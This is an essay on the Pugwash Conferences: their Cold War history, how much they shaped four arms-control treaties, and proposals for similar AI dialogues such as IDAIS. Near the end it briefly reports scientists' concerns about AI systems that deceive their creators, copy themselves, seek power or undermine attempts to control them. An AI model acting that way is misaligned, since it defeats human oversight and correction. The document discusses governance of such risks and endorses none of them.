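# The Pugwash Conferences as a model for scientists' dialogue on AI risk

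## How Pugwash began and how it worked

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings where scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. Policy specialists and former officials later joined them. Twenty-two scientists held the first meeting in July 1957 in Pugwash, the fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, that gave the conferences their name. The organisation that runs them has the same name and is still active. Participants and some historians say it contributed to several Cold War arms control treaties, and since 2023 some scientists and writers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence.

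### From the hydrogen bomb to Nova Scotia

The founders were reacting to the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, and especially to fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that sometimes lands far away. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was much larger than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, the crew developed radiation sickness, and one of them died. Until then governments had developed the new weapon quickly and in secret. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, argue that the accident broke the secrecy. Newspapers around the world covered it, and scientists began to challenge officials who said that fallout did little harm to health.

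Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was one of those scientists. He had worked on the British atomic bomb project and then, from February 1944, at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. He had justified the work to himself as insurance against a German bomb, and he asked to leave late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its attempt. Back in Britain, he moved into medical physics and studied the effects of radiation on living things. In 1955 he showed that Bravo had caused far more contamination than officials had admitted, because a final fission stage in the bomb had raised its radioactivity about fortyfold.

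On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, later known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, to a packed press conference in London. Its eleven signatories were Russell, Albert Einstein (who had signed shortly before his death that April), Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Nine of them already had Nobel Prizes. Infeld, a Pole, was the only one from the Soviet bloc, but Joliot-Curie was a French communist, and he worked closely on the text with Russell, who was firmly anti-communist. The signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the survival of the human race in doubt, urged governments to settle their disputes by peaceful means, and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" and appraise the danger.

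That conference took two years to arrange. Russell insisted that it look politically neutral, which meant keeping it separate from existing bodies such as the communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers, whose president was Joliot-Curie. Funding was the other difficulty. Four days after the press conference, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, offered to pay for everything if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020), Russell's circle found this condition unacceptable. They also turned down the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, and they went back to Eaton.

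The twenty-two scientists who came to his lodge lived and worked in ten countries. Seven came from the United States and one from China. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four from the Soviet Union, though some lists of participants have three. The scientists agreed to try to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists, and educate the public. Public education soon became secondary. Kraft and Sachse describe an openly elitist body whose main strategy was to gain access to government circles.

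### Eaton's money

Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, and he hosted another at Pugwash in 1959. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff also transcribed papers overnight and compiled the proceedings. The organisers tried to manage without them at Baden, Austria, in July 1959, but the meeting went poorly, and Rotblat blamed the lack of proper organisation.

But Eaton was also a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and he enjoyed publicity. He told an American television audience in 1958 that communism was here to stay, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet government. He also ran other retreats at the same lodge, and neither he nor the newspapers made much effort to distinguish them from the scientists' conferences, so readers could easily mistake his opinions for those of Pugwash.

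The break with Eaton came in September 1960, when a news agency reported him as saying that "his" next conference would meet in Moscow because the US State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse, the three Americans on the organising committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor shaped their content, and that from then on he could attend only as a guest and could not pay for anything. They also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but the conferences kept it.

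The separation was less complete than they had promised in their letter. In 1967 the Americans were short of money for a conference in Ronneby, Sweden, and a fundraiser asked Eaton for $10,000, as the historian Paul Rubinson writes in his chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), edited by Kraft and Sachse.

### How a conference ran

The participants at the first meeting set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Powell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. It grew to nine in 1958, with three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee met two or three times a year, usually in London. It chose the place and programme for each conference and decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Rotblat ran the office, as secretary from 1957 and as secretary-general from 1959 to 1973, and held the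 only permanent seat during those years.

The committee invited people as individuals. They came "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it in 1962. Pugwash had no formal membership. Anyone who had attended once was a "Pugwashite", but being invited one year did not guarantee an invitation the next.

The meetings lasted three to five days, in a different city each time. Participants circulated papers in advance and then argued over them in closed sessions, on the understanding that nobody would later attribute remarks to individual speakers. The organisers kept small rooms free for impromptu talks, and they arranged banquets, concerts and walks partly so that people could speak away from the table. Attendance rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962. The committee began to divide the work, making working groups a regular part of the programme in 1961, and in 1964 study groups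 took on single subjects such as European security and biological weapons.

In 1958 the committee called for national groups, and there were ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each group followed nuclear developments in its own country, reported to the committee every year and paid an annual contribution. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid for the conference. This solved the problem with Eaton's funding, but Kraft and colleagues point out that the arrangement had a political side, because the national scientific institutions in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany also acted as go-betweens for scientists and the state.

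After each conference the committee issued a public statement of findings and recommendations and sent the proceedings to heads of government. The organisers otherwise kept publicity low and hoped for more from participants privately telling officials at home what they had heard. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who sat on President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, returned from the second conference in 1958 and told the committee and the president that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger the United States. After the Moscow conference of 1960 he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on such a ban. Rabinowitch got a less favourable hearing in March 1960, when he tried to persuade Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, of the conferences' value. Kistiakowsky replied that he was not at all sure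 of it.

Diplomats and scholars now call such meetings Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between people from different countries who do not speak for their governments but may have access to them. (Track I is official diplomacy.) Participants can try out an idea without committing a government to it. Around 1967, Rotblat called Pugwash an unofficial channel in which ideas "could be ventilated" before governments took them up.

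Pugwashites occasionally carried private messages between governments, outside official diplomacy. In the summer of 1967 two Frenchmen from Pugwash circles, the biologist Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, travelled to Hanoi with an American proposal to stop bombing North Vietnam in return for prompt talks. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had attended Pugwash meetings, relayed messages between them and Washington. American officials gave this back channel the code name PENNSYLVANIA. It closed that October without producing talks. Robert McNamara, who took part as US secretary of defense, later credited it with laying the groundwork for the negotiations that ended the war. His judgement is generous, since the peace agreement was still more than five years away.

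### Who chose the delegates

The claim that participants represented "nobody but ourselves" was never true of all of them. Kraft and Sachse write that in the Soviet bloc and China, the state chose participants for their political reliability, briefed them before they left and debriefed them when they returned. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of recent work on Pugwash, that Soviet and Communist Party control prevented Czechoslovak scientists from participating independently. China's government managed its delegation to pursue state interests, which broke the rule that participants attend as individuals. As early as 1971, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted whether a body that included official delegations always counted as non-governmental.

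Two other chapters in the same volume as Rubinson's, by Fabian Lüscher on the Soviet Union and Doubravka Olšáková on Czechoslovakia, describe these scientists as finding some room for manoeuvre and feeling loyalty to their colleagues abroad as well as to the Party. The Western organisers also understood well that the control was useful, because a Soviet academician with a line to the Kremlin could say less than a dissident might, but his government would hear what he had been told. Western participants were free to criticise their governments but often had trouble getting anyone in them to listen.

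American officials also took an interest. At times US delegates stayed in close touch with the White House, which raised their standing with their foreign counterparts. The State Department tried to limit them. In the early 1960s, according to Evangelista and colleagues, it barred advisers to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. Rubinson found in British files that by 1965 the department was declining to send an official representative, so that it could more easily disown a conference that went badly, while discreetly briefing the Americans who attended. He also found that in 1963 the Foreign Office had asked whether the Americans had any plans to plant official views at that year's conference in Dubrovnik.

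Governments on both sides tried to steer the meetings, but the American government had much less control over its scientists. An American scientist could ignore the State Department and still go to the next conference.

### The charge of being a Communist front

In May 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Senator Thomas Dodd, published *The Pugwash Conferences: A Staff Analysis*. Dodd's staff portrayed the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes, citing Eaton's role as evidence. They claimed that Communist scientists arrived as captives of a political dogma and that Western scientists, though they sometimes argued hard, could not compete with them. Rubinson harshly criticises the research, which relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing publications, and he reads the document as an attempt to stop anyone in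 power from taking the scientists seriously. It had little immediate effect, but conservative senators revived the accusation in 1963 during hearings on the treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1964 President Johnson's staff refused to send the conference the customary greeting after a State Department official warned that doing so might hurt Johnson in an election year.

Pugwash's public statements were a better reason to criticize it than the one Dodd's staff gave. The 1964 conference, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, produced a press release reporting one working group's unanimous opposition to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat for Soviet affairs, complained that such statements served Soviet propaganda. Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the American group, did not really deny it, but answered that discussions with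 some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe were worth giving the Soviets a small propaganda advantage. Rotblat replied in a 1998 lecture that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved accordingly.

Historians who have worked in the archives mostly agree with Rotblat that Pugwash was not a Soviet front, though they confirm much of what made people suspicious. Kraft and Sachse, who call Pugwash "both a bridge and a battleground", accept that Moscow saw it as a resource for its own purposes. They also show that its Western leaders knew this, guarded against it, and broke with a rich patron rather than look partisan. Nothing in this record shows the Continuing Committee, which had a Western majority and an office in London, taking direction from Moscow as a front organisation would. Soviet hawks, for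 their part, thought Pugwash served Western imperialism. Critics who called it a Soviet front did have a point about Soviet influence over particular delegates and statements.

### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize jointly to Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences. Its citation honoured them for trying to make nuclear weapons matter less in world politics and, eventually, to get rid of them altogether.

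The prize does not settle what Pugwash achieved, although people often cite it as though it did. The committee honoured Pugwash's efforts, named no treaty in that sentence, and did not try to separate Pugwash's contribution from that of diplomats, official science advisers or mass protest. Kraft and colleagues take the award as a sign that the work mattered politically, which seems a fair but limited conclusion. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but say only that it may have influenced policy directly.

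Pugwash's direct influence on policy is hard to document. Its leaders preferred to do business in person or by telephone, kept thin minutes and were wary of putting anything sensitive on paper, and many of the government records that might fill the gap are still classified. To show that Pugwash helped to produce the 1963 test ban, for example, or the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a historian has to trace a particular argument from a Pugwash meeting to an official who then acted on it.

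## Evidence for Pugwash's influence on four arms control treaties

Three questions help in judging whether Pugwash influenced a treaty: whether participants discussed the idea before governments adopted it, whether there is a documented route from their meetings to somebody who could act on it, and whether the outcome would have been different without Pugwash. Many claims of Pugwash's influence rest only on the fact that scientists discussed an idea a few years before governments signed a treaty on it.

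The evidence is uneven, and much of it is testimony from participants, who knew what happened at the meetings but wanted the work to have mattered. Government archives and private papers can sometimes show who told what to whom. A few scholars have also written case studies that try to work out what would have happened without Pugwash, but their reliability depends on the testimony and documents they use. Pugwash's rule against attributing remarks makes its influence harder to establish. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) reports that after forty years the organisation had still not found a way to release participants from the rule.

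### Millionshchikov's list

Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet delegation, made the boldest claim for Pugwash's influence. In September 1972 he drafted a report on fifteen years of Pugwash for the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In it, he credited Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test ban, the Seabed Treaty (which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor), the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty on missile defence, and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista quotes the report from the Academy's archive (2023, in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*).

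He was well placed to know, but he was reporting to the heads of his own Academy about work he had led, so he had good reason to make the results look good, whether or not he was seeking continued support. His wording is more careful than the list. He wrote that several Pugwash proposals later came up at government level and "were used in working out international agreements and treaties", which could describe a large influence or a very small one.

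Western participants made similar claims. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) expressed "little doubt" that the conferences had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small nuclear force, or minimum deterrent, partway through disarmament. It cited the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and at the official talks in Geneva. But this match is weak evidence, because by then officials and academics in several countries were reading the same books on arms control.

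### The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

On 5 August 1963 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Seismometers pick up underground explosions, but in the early 1960s their readings did not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send teams to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, which the Soviet side regarded as a cover for spying. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) records that Soviet negotiators offered three inspections a year in July 1960, and that the Americans were still asking for twenty the following spring. The Americans later lowered their figure, but only to about eight.

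Three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way round this at Pugwash in 1962. Their "black boxes" were sealed seismic stations that would stand on Soviet soil and record automatically, without foreign staff. More recordings would mean fewer unexplained tremors, and so fewer reasons to send inspectors. British Pugwash (2025) counts this among the discussions that influenced the treaty.

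The proposal reached governments quickly. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, answered questions about it in the House of Commons that November. He said that any idea that might narrow the gap with Moscow deserved careful study, but that this one would need a very large number of boxes, which somebody would have to service and the host country might tamper with (Hansard, 1962). His officials called such tampering "spoofing". He still thought on-site inspection was necessary. At the Geneva talks in December, the Soviet government named sites for the boxes. It had already revived its offer of three inspections.

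Neither side conceded enough on inspections, so the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for black boxes or any other seismic stations on anybody's territory. The idea of unmanned stations was not new either, since an official American panel had suggested using large numbers of them in 1959. The United States and Britain had also submitted a draft treaty that did not cover underground tests in August 1962, almost a year before the signing in Moscow.

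A better argument for Pugwash is that it educated people who later held office. Jerome Wiesner, who had brought home Soviet views on a test ban from the conferences, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Jacobson and Stein think that the new senior officials probably did more to change American policy that year than the technical review Kennedy ordered. But Kennedy had already promised vigorous negotiations during his election campaign. Being scientists also didn't guarantee agreement. At official technical talks in 1959, according to an article in Physics Today, American and Soviet experts split along national lines in interpreting the seismic data.

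Public alarm over fallout probably mattered more. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who has worked on arms control for decades, puts the total yield of tests by the end of 1962 at over 500 megatons. Researchers in St Louis were measuring radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth, and opposition to testing had spread worldwide. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), von Hippel calls the result an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty. It dealt with the fallout but let weapons development continue through underground tests, which is roughly what one would expect if governments were responding mainly to parents' fears.

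Private diplomacy also helped, but the best-known private diplomat, Norman Cousins, worked outside Pugwash. Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner against testing, visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963 and carried messages between him and Kennedy. Khrushchev complained that he had offered three inspections because he believed Washington would accept them, but the Americans had then asked for more. Cousins reported this to Kennedy and urged him to make a fresh start. That June, in a conciliatory speech at American University, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. Both leaders had also just come through the Cuban missile crisis. Given these other influences, the treaty seems unlikely to have failed without the black boxes.

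### The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The specific evidence that Pugwash influenced the treaty is its entry on Millionshchikov's list. This evidence is thin because the entry does not identify a proposal, a messenger or a decision.

Governments were already discussing the wider spread of nuclear weapons by 1960. That year, according to Jacobson and Stein, the UN General Assembly passed an Irish resolution against it. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution, and the United States abstained because of French objections.

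One possible connection is the shared NATO nuclear force, which a Pugwash working group opposed in 1964. The plan was a major obstacle to this treaty because Moscow would not sign anything that might give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Washington later let the plan lapse, but it had many other critics, some of them inside the American government, and Pugwash's opposition does not show that it influenced anyone in Washington. A historian might still find evidence in the archives that it did.

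### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its work on the subject began in August 1959, when 26 people met at Pugwash to discuss chemical and biological warfare. Perry Robinson calls this the first time in the Cold War that scientists from East and West with relevant expertise had done so. One of them, the Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin, gave an estimated lethal dose for a class of nerve agents whose identity was still secret in the West. The US Army did not publish its own estimates for another twenty years or so. The participants at the meeting thought biological weapons would be far harder to inspect than nuclear ones, and did not recommend further work.

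The subject came up again at the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, where two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raška, presented a paper calling for talks on biological disarmament. A few participants continued the discussion on the beach, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent that summer studying biological weapons at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The group wanted to try out laboratory inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral European countries. The next year's conference set up a study group to plan these inspections, and 64 people from 16 countries took part in its seven meetings between 1964 and 1969.

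Pugwash had no money for research. The Swedish government, which did, was planning an institute for peace research and asked Pugwash, among others, for advice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966 and took over the trial inspections, along with a project on detecting microbes quickly. From late 1968 SIPRI also sent draft chapters of a large study of chemical and biological warfare to the diplomats negotiating in Geneva.

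The negotiators made limited use of this work. By early 1971 they were deciding to leave serious verification, the purpose of the trial inspections, out of the treaty. SIPRI, a Pugwash offshoot, also publicly opposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical ones for later, the step that made the treaty possible. Its staff feared that this would amount to condoning chemical warfare while the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Pugwash study group had taken the opposite view in October 1965, when its members chose to work on biological weapons alone because chemical weapons were too well established to ban quickly.

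Perry Robinson puts more weight on personal contacts. In May 1967 Henry Kissinger attended a Pugwash workshop on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, where the biological group was also meeting. Perry Robinson writes that Meselson gave Kissinger his first exposure to serious thinking about biological arms control there. Two years later, as national security adviser, Kissinger became the main influence on President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. In London, SIPRI had contacts with the ministers behind a British proposal for a separate biological treaty. Perry Robinson names Fred Mulley, the minister immediately responsible, and asks whether the convention would have come about without such contacts.

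Perry Robinson helped do this work, first at SIPRI and then in Pugwash's later study groups, and he calls his conclusions tentative. The Kissinger story is also open to doubt, because Kissinger and Meselson were colleagues at Harvard and did not need to go to Czechoslovakia to talk about germ warfare. Meselson had taken up the subject in a summer job at a government agency before he joined the discussions at Dubrovnik. But Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist and one of the most active American Pugwashites, had suggested that job, so the Pugwash network may have mattered even where the conferences did not.

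Both governments had their own reasons. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 after an official review. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its military saw little use for biological weapons, and poorer countries might have copied them. In July 1968, Mulley argued to the British cabinet that it made diplomatic sense to start with biological weapons, because talks on chemical weapons were stuck. The United States would not ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of both. Pugwash and SIPRI probably gave these officials better arguments and may have saved them time, but the evidence falls well short of showing that there would have been no treaty without the two organizations.

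### The ABM Treaty (1972)

The evidence for Pugwash's influence is strongest for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and from 1974 to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Missile defences can prompt a rival to build more warheads, which is a reason to limit them. If one country builds interceptors that can stop most of its rival's missiles, the rival can no longer be sure of hitting back. It then adds warheads until enough of them would get through, which usually costs less than the interceptors did. Something like this happened in the 1960s. The Soviet Union put 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States, by von Hippel's account, responded with multiple-warhead missiles that added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

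Missile defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit by a surprise strike. If both countries have interceptors, each has a reason to fire first, because it would then face a weaker reply.

American scientists developed this argument at home, and Pugwash let them try it on Soviet scientists when there were hardly any other places to meet them. British Pugwash recounts that Millionshchikov argued for Soviet missile defences at the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. In smaller meetings that year, the Americans continued to argue that such systems would not be effective against a determined adversary, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*. By the end of the year, Millionshchikov was noticeably more sympathetic to this view. Evangelista reports in *Unarmed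 Forces* (1999), his book on scientists and Soviet policy, that two Americans who had met Millionshchikov before and after these talks thought the talks had changed his mind.

Much of the persuading took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS), a small offshoot of Pugwash that Doty and Millionshchikov co-chaired. It met between 1961 and 1975, often just after a Pugwash conference. The same people could return to the same argument year after year without having to agree on a press statement. American officials had wanted something like this. Perry Robinson cites State Department papers from the time in which Walt Rostow, then a White House adviser, asks for "serious discussions between technicians" and less propaganda.

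The Soviet scientists then had to persuade their own government. Evangelista argues that they had an advantage over the Americans because Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. Some of the Soviet Pugwashites, or their superiors in the Academy, knew party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Alexei Kosygin, and members of the commission that handled arms control.

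Soviet leaders took some notice. Evangelista found that they heard about a disagreement over missile defence between a scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation at the 1967 conference. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a SADS meeting. Evangelista also thinks a KGB officer among the Soviet participants may have reported directly to the leaders. The timing is consistent with Pugwash influence. In June 1967 Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences at his summit with President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, but within about three years Soviet negotiators were themselves proposing strict limits.

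Evangelista found very little direct evidence that scientists put the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. Soviet secrecy may well explain why, but von Hippel's claim that the Soviet scientists "convinced their leadership" still goes further than the documents do. Kubbig (1998), a political scientist who worked through sources that nobody had systematically evaluated, is more reserved. He concludes that Pugwash was historically important as a forum for communication, and that the same sources reveal its limitations.

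The Soviet Union might have accepted limits without Pugwash. Its leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials, who made it at Glassboro and again during the negotiations. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted some kind of arms control agreement. Soviet negotiators did come to use the Americans' strategic vocabulary, but they may have done so because it was the easiest way to reach a deal.

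Whether Pugwash was necessary to the Soviet decision to give up missile defence depends mostly on what Soviet leaders thought of their own technology. If their advisers had already told them that it would not work, they were giving up almost nothing, and the scientists' worries about stability made little difference. If the leaders still had hopes for it, as Evangelista believes, then an eagerness for agreements hardly seems enough to explain the decision, and the scientists' argument may have been decisive. The surviving evidence fits the two accounts about equally well, so there is perhaps an even chance that Pugwash was necessary. That is a lot for a private conference, though less than its admirers usually claim.

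American politics is the main rival explanation. In 1967 Johnson, under pressure from Republicans over a supposed gap in missile defence, approved a national system. The Army then decided to put the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress began to listen to scientists who had been saying the system would be easy to defeat. In August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Von Hippel concludes that Nixon had to trade the American system away while he could still get something for it.

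This explains well why Washington was ready to make a deal, but not why Moscow was. If Soviet leaders had still believed in their own interceptors, they could have waited for Congress to cancel the American ones. They had come to value missile defence less, and the arguments they first heard through Pugwash are one of the two or three plausible explanations.

The table sets the four treaties against the three questions.

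| Treaty | Discussed at Pugwash before governments adopted it? | Documented route to decision-makers? | Different outcome without Pugwash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Partly. Pugwash scientists proposed the black boxes, but governments had already drafted a ban without underground tests | Yes. The proposal reached London and Moscow within months | Probably not. The treaty did not use the boxes |
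| Non-Proliferation (1968) | Not established. Ireland had raised the idea at the UN by 1960 | Not established. Millionshchikov's list names the treaty | Unknown |
| Biological Weapons (1972) | Yes, from 1963 | Yes, through Kissinger and Mulley, though largely on Perry Robinson's word | Perhaps a later treaty. Britain and the United States had their own reasons |
| ABM (1972) | Yes, from 1964, though the argument came from American scientists | In part. The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but there is little direct evidence of what they told them | Possibly, at about even odds |

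## Calls for a Pugwash for AI and the dialogues already under way

People who call for a "Pugwash for AI" want different things. Some want a broad movement to connect the many existing efforts to govern AI. Others want eminent scientists from rival countries to meet privately and then tell governments what they agree on, which is much closer to the original meeting in Nova Scotia.

### What the callers want

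In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published in July 2023, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a broad movement of scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Slaughter is a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé is a former head of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Governments and international bodies had already started scores of initiatives, so the movement would mostly connect the people behind them and press for wide adoption of whatever they agreed on.

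Much of their article is about institutions. They list four jobs that need doing: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making AI safe, and managing geopolitical risks. For safety, they point to a proposed observatory that would collect evidence of harm, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and they think a body with the power to act on that evidence is also needed. For regulation, they prefer a loose network of self-governing groups like the ones that run the internet. They suggest nothing comparable for geopolitical risks, although that is the only job on the list that Pugwash did. They also don't mention closed meetings or a regular circle of participants, so their plan takes little from Pugwash except its name and prestige.

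The following year, *Noema* editor Nathan Gardels argued in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Pugwash already had a successor in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. He thought corporate money and governments' security worries had put AI development in the hands of the most ambitious and least cautious people, and that only "disinterested scientists" who knew the technology from the inside had the moral weight to correct this. He also credited Pugwash with influencing five arms control agreements, more than the evidence supports. Gardels has a stake in the matter, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting he was praising.

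### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

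Nineteen people signed the statement from Ditchley, which appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to make developers register models above a certain capability level, to monitor large data centres, and to require independent audits of the most advanced models. They also wanted governments to define red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. They thought leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

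The Ditchley statement did not specify the red lines, but participants at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, did. According to the organisers' website, International Dialogues on AI Safety, they proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that carry out cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this time. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives, and the organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic.

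The participants discussed how to enforce a ban when they met in Venice in September 2024. In recommendations that Gardels printed in full, they proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response). States might eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance.

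The Venice participants also wanted the scrutiny of a model to depend on what it could do. Limited testing would be enough for models below an early-warning threshold. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design keeps the chance of harm low, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Finally, the statement proposed global funds for research on safety and verification, including research on ways for one state to check another's claims, for example about large training runs, without exposing private information.

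The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Its participants cited growing evidence that existing AI systems could, and sometimes did, undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They repeated the call for mandatory safety evaluations, asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and urged more work on systems that are safe by design. They then met Chinese officials and technology executives again. The organisers announced a fifth meeting for early 2026.

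IDAIS uses more of the Pugwash method than any other AI dialogue described here. Senior scientists from rival countries meet for a few days, in a different place each time, and take what they have agreed to people in power. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, signed all four statements. Bringing back the same people is probably the most useful practice to copy, because the Soviet-American group that argued over missile defence also depended on it. But IDAIS relies more on public statements than Pugwash did. Signatures show everyone what prominent Chinese scientists have endorsed, though people who know they will have to sign a statement may be slower to try out ideas their governments dislike.

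Gardels's word "disinterested" does not fit all of the signatories. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed in Beijing, as did the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A researcher at the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Other signatories are close to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements, and an executive of a Singaporean government agency signed the Venice one. IDAIS has at times been what diplomats call Track 1.5 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part. These connections weaken Gardels's case for the scientists' moral authority, but they may well make the meetings more useful, because these signatories could act on what they signed.

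There is little sign that the officials have acted on it. The organisers describe meetings with officials but do not name a law, regulation or company policy that resulted. Pugwash's defenders can name people who carried specific arguments into government. For IDAIS, the public account goes no further than the organisers' own report that officials were enthusiastic in Beijing.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

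The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants are closer to government than most AI scientists. Two of the Americans, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, are former officials, and Hass worked on Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to the United States. Like Pugwash, the dialogue is private and ongoing, but it does not issue public declarations. It resembles the small Soviet-American study group more than the large Pugwash conferences, because it involves two countries and focuses on military risk.

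Hass and Edelman described the dialogue's purpose in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode recorded at a United Nations conference. Edelman mainly argued that participants can look for overlap between the two countries' policies while the governments keep "total deniability". Officials also have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, so they depend on outsiders for some of their ideas. Hass recalled meetings where the group seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden progress. Edelman conceded that unofficial talks can never claim better access than official ones.

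Neither man named a policy that the dialogue had changed, so outsiders have only the participants' general assurance that the talks are useful. The two may have been discreet, since a participant who boasts of influencing a government makes that influence harder for the government to deny. Historians of Pugwash also have difficulty identifying policies that its talks changed.

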